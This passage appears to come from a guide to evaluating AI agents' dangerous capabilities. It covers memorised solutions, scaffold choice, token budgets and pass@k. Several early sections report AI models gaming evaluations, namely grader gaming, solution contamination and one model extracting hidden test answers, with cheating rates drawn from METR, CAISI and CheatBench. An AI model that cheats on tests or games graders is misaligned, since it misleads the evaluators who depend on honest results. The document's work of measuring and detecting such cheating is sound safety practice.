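All these corrections raise the score, but some successes also need correcting, because a model may have memorized a solution from its training data. METR advises testers to filter such solutions out of the training data and to collect specific evidence before they exclude a task. That evidence could be long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that showed a poor understanding of the problem. An unusually good result is not enough by itself. If the evidence is sound, the testers drop the task and recalculate the weights of the others.

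METR sets a stricter standard for dismissing successes than for dismissing failures, because a developer that wants its model to look safe could call every inconvenient success spurious. After a success, testers should change the task and rerun it only if the agent or task code has a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

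Agents can also find an answer or a loophole during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe cases from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. On two public benchmarks, CAISI found that successful cheating accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of logs in each category it reported. On an internal set of tasks about known software flaws, the share was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

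Those logs came from models released up to 2025. Cheating affected the result much more when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In some runs the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

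METR normally counts a run with a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those runs gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure assumes the model can't do tasks that it may never have honestly attempted. It would also put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure assumes skills that the model didn't show and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour figure has such a wide interval because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

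A run in which the model cheats resembles a spurious failure, because it is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the task properly. The natural remedy is to close the loophole, state the rules clearly and run the task again. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. The probability of cheating also varies by model, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. One of CheatBench's creators told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

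METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It believed that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, and that it was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

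Later tasks may make failed runs even harder to sort. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also reports in its full title that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a verdict doesn't identify a step where the run went wrong, so a tester has less evidence for deciding whether the failure was fixable.

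### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer who didn't run the test can still find many of these problems in the scores and transcripts. Most of the signs below come from METR's guidelines, the UK AI Security Institute's study, and Kirgis and colleagues.

| Sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Low success even on easy tasks | Poor elicitation |
| Some success on very hard tasks, or one task far above others of similar difficulty | Lucky guesses, a wrong difficulty estimate, memorization or a loophole |
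| Scores on one task that jump about, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 | Crashes, ambiguous instructions or a lucky guess |
| A task that almost every agent fails, or that stronger models fail more often | A broken task or answer key |
| A much higher score on the development set than on the test set | An agent tuned too closely to the development tasks |
| Many messages without a tool call, or long messages announcing that the task is impossible | The agent has given up, or the prompt doesn't suit it |
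| The same action repeated until the run ends | A loop that a better scaffold might break |
| Little or no use of a reasoning mode that the testers had switched on | A setting that isn't working as intended |

Such counts can change what a score means. In the UK AI Security Institute's scaffold, a model that followed the instructions would call a tool in nearly every message, but three of the nine models did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. Another model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs, mostly because it kept refusing. The institute concluded that it could not comment on whether that model could solve those tasks.

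It also matters when a bug is found. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many agents on several benchmarks, found a major bug in one scaffold only after it had finished evaluating the agent, and had to remove the results.

Reading a handful of transcripts will reveal a fault that affects a third of the runs, but it will probably miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain a successful cheat, a random sample of 100 transcripts has about a 74% chance of containing none. CAISI therefore recommends that evaluators use AI tools to help search the transcripts. CAISI had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, which guards against false alarms but not cases the tools missed.

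## Choosing and improving the agent scaffold

Many of the faults testers find in transcripts are in the scaffold. A tool hangs, the history drops something the agent needed, or nothing stops a loop. Testers can fix these one at a time, but they also have to decide whether a different scaffold would do better. Published comparisons differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. On one benchmark, changing the scaffold raised a model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. On another set of tasks, METR found no clear difference between its own general-purpose scaffolds and two commercial coding agents.

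### What a scaffold decides

A scaffold determines what text the model receives at each step and what happens to its reply. In ReAct, the simplest common design, the model writes its reasoning and names an action. The scaffold then carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer.

More elaborate designs divide the work among several calls to the same model. In METR's Triframe scaffold, before each action, one call advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The scaffold then takes only the best-rated action. A planner-then-executor scaffold makes the model write a plan before it can use any tool, then hands the plan to a fresh conversation. A map-reduce scaffold has the model split up the task, gives each piece to a separate call and combines the answers.

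These choices raise scores in different ways. Tools add capabilities the model lacks, as when Project Naptime's debugger let GPT-4 Turbo test its guesses on a running program. Memory management determines what information is still available to the model after 200 steps. Planning and checking use extra calls to choose or review an action. Format checks and retries keep answers from failing for trivial reasons, such as a stray space.

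### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at other games.

OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blamed two features of the official scaffold for Sol's low score. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games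 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard scaffold is the same for every provider, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

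| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, thousands of dollars | Provider Adapter cost, thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each scaffold's best result across six settings. At equal reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so giving both scaffolds the same dollar budget would not have removed its advantage. ARC Prize says the Standard scaffold already provides all the information needed to solve each game. The difference therefore came from how well Astra could retain and reuse information.

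In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting really switches off private reasoning, there was little of it to preserve, which would suggest that much of the gain came from a fuller record of the game. OpenAI's explanation had put more weight on the retained reasoning.

### Planning and checking on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 of these questions, drawn from two difficulty levels. Each model attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds, which were ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

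The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds on the 86 harder questions. A fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service had ended many runs of the Claude models, mostly in the two structured scaffolds, so Starace calculated the gaps with and without the affected runs.

| Model | Affected runs count as failures | Affected runs excluded |
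|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The main result is a 28-point gap for Opus, which scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with three roles. Excluding the faulty runs is reasonable because neither the model nor the scaffold caused the faults. But it may have removed harder questions from one side of the comparison, since an agent that has to fetch more pages is more likely to encounter a fault. The true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 28 points.

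The scaffolds also had different tools, which adds to the uncertainty about the cause. ReAct had a web browser that the agent operates page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In the statistical analysis for Opus, both structured scaffolds had nearly the same advantage over ReAct, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the division of labour.

The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence about planning and checking. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. But planning first hurt Haiku on the easier questions, where it scored 22.6%, clearly below its score in either of the other scaffolds.

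Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With faulty runs excluded, this held for the Claude models only on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. However, all the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and a model that already plans in its reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

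### Scaffolds that a stronger model builds

Testers can hand much of the work of improving a scaffold to another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what people in short scenes believe and want. Each builder received 195 of the questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions, studied the errors and revised the code until it submitted a final version.

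Of the study's 72 runs, 57 targeted GPT-5.4-mini. In those runs, average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.763, and every run beat the starting score. The best run reached 0.912, close to the 0.939 achieved with a human-designed scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold.

Much of this improvement may not reflect GPT-5.4-mini's own ability. The builders could write ordinary code that answered questions without calling the model, and in the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In one scaffold built by Claude Opus 4.7, code and rules answered practically all of the questions and scored 0.879, so that score measures Opus 4.7's programming. Among runs that recorded the source of each answer, accuracy was higher when a larger share of answers came from code (a correlation of 0.72).

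For a safety test, the combined score is the relevant one if the actor can download the finished scaffold. If the actor has only the weak model, the runs in which GPT-5.4-mini built its own scaffold are a better guide. In those runs it gained 0.217 on one coding platform and 0.168 on another. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold that let it execute code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for each game. An actor with access to Astra and a similar scaffold could expect the same help, because Astra wrote the code itself.

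The gains were smaller for a stronger target model. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.761 to 0.871 on average, and one benchmark accounted for 96% of the improvement. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold lowered the model's score. Qian and colleagues attribute the pattern to the room left for improvement, which correlated at 0.75 with the gain. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a model that already scores 0.98 can't gain more than 0.02. This limit doesn't explain the losses, which show that extra rules and instructions can spoil answers a model would otherwise get right.

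The number of times builders checked a scaffold on the sample questions, about five on average, had almost no relation to its final score. The effort that went into each revision mattered more. Scaffolds built by Opus 4.7 averaged 0.711 when it reasoned briefly and 0.856 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR measures time horizons mostly with the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls METR's scaffold "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents, and argues that METR's chart therefore misses much of the recent progress.

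METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with METR's own, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR resampled the data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat its Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Codex may therefore have done worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

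Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that both products mainly serve users who check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks run unsupervised. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

This is good evidence that the critics' "almost certainly" was too strong, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds are equal. Time horizon estimates have wide intervals, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. METR adds that its versions of the two products were still rough and that better prompts might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. Early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in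 Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds affect scores on four benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Six models answered the same items directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. ReAct and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin the study had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

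Most of the items were multiple-choice questions, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split them up, so the model was in effect answering an open question. Even without a scaffold, switching the same items between multiple-choice and open versions moved most scores by 5 to 20 points. In a further experiment, Gringras used a scaffold that gave the whole question to three model calls and combined their answers. With the format fixed, this scaffold did about as well as direct questioning. Both scored 772 out of 1,100 on multiple-choice items, and on open items the scaffold scored 837 and direct questioning 843.

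These small effects are weak evidence about agents on long tasks. The ReAct scaffold in the study offered a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, and it called the model again only if the model used one of them. That happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended after a single reply, much as they would have without a scaffold. The benchmarks also measure how a model tends to behave rather than the most it can do. The averages hid large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy items and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

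### When the choice matters

A scaffold makes a large difference when it fixes a problem that was limiting the model's performance. Astra lacked a record of its own earlier work, and GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent at reasoning that code could do reliably. Long tasks have more such problems to fix, because an observation lost at step 10 can still cause a failure at step 100.

The choice of scaffold matters little when a task takes a single reply, when the score is already near the maximum, or when both scaffolds supply the essentials. For example, ReAct and Claude Code both let the model run commands, see the results and continue, and Claude Code's additional to-do lists and helper agents did not visibly improve the outcome.

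Testers can't assume that the problem will go away as models get stronger, since Astra is among the most capable models yet released and showed one of the largest gaps on record. They can check for a gap with little extra work by running at least one alternative scaffold on a sample of tasks, as Starace recommends. The alternative should differ in memory and tools as well as prompts.

### Comparing scaffolds fairly

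The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes how the institute's researchers run such comparisons. They establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test data out of development, fix egregious failures, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

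The baseline should have the same tools as the new scaffold, unless the tools are what the testers want to compare. Otherwise they won't know whether the tools or the structure made the difference, which was Starace's problem. The benchmark's instructions can also interfere with a scaffold. In a trial by Gringras, a restrictive system prompt from the benchmark stopped another scaffold from working as designed in all ten cases.

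Budgets should be equal, and large enough that neither scaffold is still improving when it reaches the limit. METR allowed 8 million tokens in each scaffold for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When it plotted score against tokens used, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off. A second measurement with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon, so the budget probably didn't explain the result. Engineering time also counts as a budget. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper, and less on the others.

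Only the test set gives a fair score for the chosen scaffold, because the winner's development score will tend to be too high even if nobody has overfitted. Suppose five scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and testers try each on 100 development tasks. If the errors in their scores are independent, the top scorer will appear, on average, about 6 percentage points better than it is.

The inflation was small in the model-built scaffolds, where the best score on the sample questions exceeded the final score by 0.021 on average. The final scores appear to cover all 3,900 questions, including the 195 that the builders had seen, but this 5% overlap can have raised them by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Inflation is a much greater concern when a team compares dozens of prompt variants on 40 development tasks.

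Small test sets can't reliably distinguish scaffolds whose success rates differ moderately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, testers need nearly 400 tasks per scaffold if each scaffold gets different tasks. If both scaffolds get the same tasks and their results differ on a fifth of them, about 155 tasks are enough. Repeating each task reduces the noise from random variation between attempts, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.

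When a model builds the scaffold, the build needs to be repeated too. Final scores differed by as much as 0.201 between builds by the same model on the same platform. Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that does best on the development questions.

Testers should read the transcripts before believing a surprising gap. Gringras found that an apparent difference of 48 points on factual questions came from a bug in the code that read the answers. METR examined the tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had fallen far behind, and rescored correct answers that its scoring code had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. This check favoured Claude Code and Codex because it covered only their failures, so the finding that they still did not win is more convincing.

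Even a careful comparison covers only the scaffolds that someone has built. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. Testers can learn some of this by recording the development score after each round of work. If the last few rounds still brought large gains, the testers stopped too early to call the result the model's limit.

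### One common scaffold or the best for each model

Using the same scaffold for every model suits comparisons between them, because a difference in scores then can't come from one team's better software. ARC Prize keeps its Standard scaffold for this purpose, and also argues that a truly general AI should be able to manage with so little help. OpenAI would rather evaluators use the settings that match its products. OpenAI gains from that choice, but its objection to a shared scaffold is fair, since discarding private reasoning puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage.

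The choice of scaffold can even change which model scores higher. On the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 76% with ReAct and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 69%. When both planned first, Gemini led by 86% to 82%. There were only 86 questions, so some of that reversal may be chance. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which the ranking of agents stayed stable although their absolute scores became hard to predict. A common scaffold may therefore be good enough for ranking models but a poor guide to how far a model is from a threshold.

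Comparing scores from two different scaffolds is worse than using either scaffold for both models. After Astra's release, many reports set its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

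An evaluation meant to bound risk should use the best scaffold for each model, even if competing companies' models are then tested differently, because an attacker will use whatever works. METR (2024) expected developers to have significantly better agents than the baseline ones it had published. Evaluators should consider any scaffold the specified actor could buy, download or build. If that actor has an ordinary account with the provider, these include the provider's own commercial agent and the memory features available to every customer.

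Testers then compare the highest held-out score among these scaffolds with the alarm level. Even that score may underestimate what an actor can achieve by trying several scaffolds on one task. In the study of model-built scaffolds, the strongest scaffolds each corrected an average of 83% of GPT-5.4-mini's original errors, but 97% of the errors were corrected by at least one of them. The actor benefits from this difference only if they can tell which answer is right, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but much harder when checking the answer takes an expert or a laboratory.

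## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Testers can let each attempt run longer or allow more attempts, but both cost money and neither has a natural limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), provides the most detailed evidence on how much these choices matter by measuring how scores change as the budget grows.

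### How the experiment worked

The team tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions. The team also used earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, which covered a partly different set of models. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent proves it has broken into something by finding a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

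Every model on the five main benchmarks used the same ReAct scaffold, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The caps were 50 million for the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million for The Last Ones. The caps count everything the model reads and writes. An agent usually rereads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens. Compaction began once the history passed 130,000 tokens.

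On the main benchmarks, a model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. A separate model ended the run if it classified three or more consecutive answers as equivalent. Each model had five runs per task without feedback and five more with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct.

The result is a cumulative success curve. For tasks scored right or wrong, let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run i has used when it first submits a correct answer. With N runs, the curve at budget t is

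y(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

One set of long runs also gives an estimate for every smaller budget, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. A run that never succeeds counts as a failure at each of these budgets.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table shows the average gain across models when the budget rose from what published evaluations usually allow to the tested cap. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

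| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Tested cap, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
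| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The errors on the two largest gains are almost as big as the gains. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task counted for more than 8 points.

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the tested token cap was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. Its score was rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath's per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score.

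The choice of starting point also explains a much larger figure that AISI published a month later. *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens, but does not specify whether this means percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the usual range. For TerminalBench, the top corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, although the median task allows only 15 minutes. Both results can be right if most of the improvement came between 1 million tokens and the top of the range.

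A tester who copies a low published budget would miss that improvement. For example, Anthropic allowed 1 million tokens per TerminalBench task when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to a survey of published evaluations by McFadyen and colleagues.

### Testing whether the curve has levelled off

A score is more informative if the curve has stopped rising by the time it reaches the cap. The study estimates the slope there as

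g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. It counts a curve as having reached a plateau if g is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, this means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other main benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

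The 1-point threshold is very sensitive to chance. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, one success adds 0.2 points, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to classify the curve as still rising. With FrontierMath's 60 runs, a single late success adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. A tester with so few tasks should look at the individual late successes rather than rely on the classification.

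A flat curve can also be misleading, because runs may have ended for reasons other than the budget. When models got no feedback, the check for repeated answers ended 92% to 100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, so a higher cap could not have helped those runs. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used up their tokens, and a higher cap might have helped them. McFadyen and colleagues accept that another scaffold or stopping rule might reveal gains where theirs found none.

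Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed a high share of the steps.

### Long tasks and newer models

AISI first found large gains from bigger budgets in cyber tests that it ran alongside the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

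Measuring high scores therefore takes increasingly large numbers of tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If gaining another 25 points required the same 25-fold increase, it would take 1.25 billion tokens.

A low token cap affects long tasks first. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions.

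Those round numbers are hard to reconcile with the exponent if the exponent describes how token use grows with human time. A task 60 times as long would then need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens, not the thousand times that the round numbers imply. The variation around the trend is also large, and the fit can include only tasks that some agent solved. A tester can use the figures to make a first guess at the token cap, but not to set the final one.

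The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks.

A low token cap can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate both how capable the latest model is and how fast models are improving. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

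AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens, but the evidence is strong for only some benchmarks. In the underlying study, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each curve rose after the model's first successes, then correlated the slope with release date. The rank correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and no higher than 0.20 on the other three benchmarks analysed. Except in the cyber tests, each correlation is based on only six models.

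Newer models improved most clearly in the range of tasks they could solve, with more tasks solved in at least two runs on all six benchmarks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Testers should therefore repeat the plateau check for each new model, because a token cap that was high enough for its predecessor may cut off tasks it could finish.

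### Calculating pass@k

Testers can also spend tokens on separate attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k succeeds. If a model makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use this formula with 12 runs per task.

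Suppose 3 of the 12 runs succeed. Then pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. There are 792 ways to choose five of the runs, and 126 of those choices contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. A common shortcut, 1 − 0.75⁵, gives 76%. The shortcut treats 25% as the exact success rate, and on average it underestimates pass@5.

Three successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 57%, which would put pass@5 between 25% and 99%. Even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

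An average over tasks can hide how successes are spread among them. A pass@1 of 25% could mean that the model solves every task a quarter of the time, or that it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing. Testers should report the number of successes per task so that readers can tell these cases apart.

### One long run or ten short ones

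If each attempt gets a full budget, adding attempts will raise pass@k or leave it unchanged. The effect of splitting a fixed budget between attempts is harder to predict. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that had a tenth each.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs start to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
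| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

The percentages are averages across models at the full cap. Scores rose most on the two benchmarks that need no tools, because a model can produce a complete answer with few tokens. On the other benchmarks, splitting a smaller budget across several attempts ended runs before they had made enough progress. The newest models gained less from extra attempts, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

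The gain measured on HealthBench is probably too high. This analysis counted a run as a success if its best score passed the median of 0.38, and the scores came from a fairly noisy automatic grader. With ten attempts, there are ten chances for a grading error to lift a poor answer above that threshold. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average score but not of the best of ten.

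### When an attacker can try again

A high pass@k describes a real danger only if the actor can make k attempts and recognise the one that worked. Wei and colleagues therefore set k to 1 for targets that can't be reset, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong attempts. Other targets can be reset, as when an attacker has copied a program to their own computer and can start again after every failure.

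For a target that can't be reset, testers should still make many runs, but use them to estimate pass@1. They should also consider whether the attacker could practise on a copy first. An attacker who doesn't care which of 100 similar companies they break into effectively has 100 first attempts, even if each company locks them out after one try.

Recognising success is usually much harder in a laboratory than in a cyber attack. A result may take weeks, and a failure may not reveal which step was wrong, so pass@10 would greatly overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work.

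Independent attempts can also understate the risk, because a real attacker learns from failures. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failed attempt worked better than plain repetition. They recommend raising both the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt until the score stops improving, and showing that it has levelled off.

### Feedback that the actor wouldn't have

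Feedback from the scorer can make a model look more capable than it would be in use. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Someone with an unsolved question has no answer key, so they could not get the larger gain.

Even the gain without feedback overstates what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in the run was correct, while a user would have to know which one to trust. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models kept their correct answers.

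Testers should give the model only the feedback the actor could get. If a real target would show that an attack had worked, the test can show it too. When the task is to give expert advice, testers should withhold feedback on correctness and score the answer the user would receive.

### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of individual successes and failures on very hard tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

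A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. It reports that Astra solved five problems at least once across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000.

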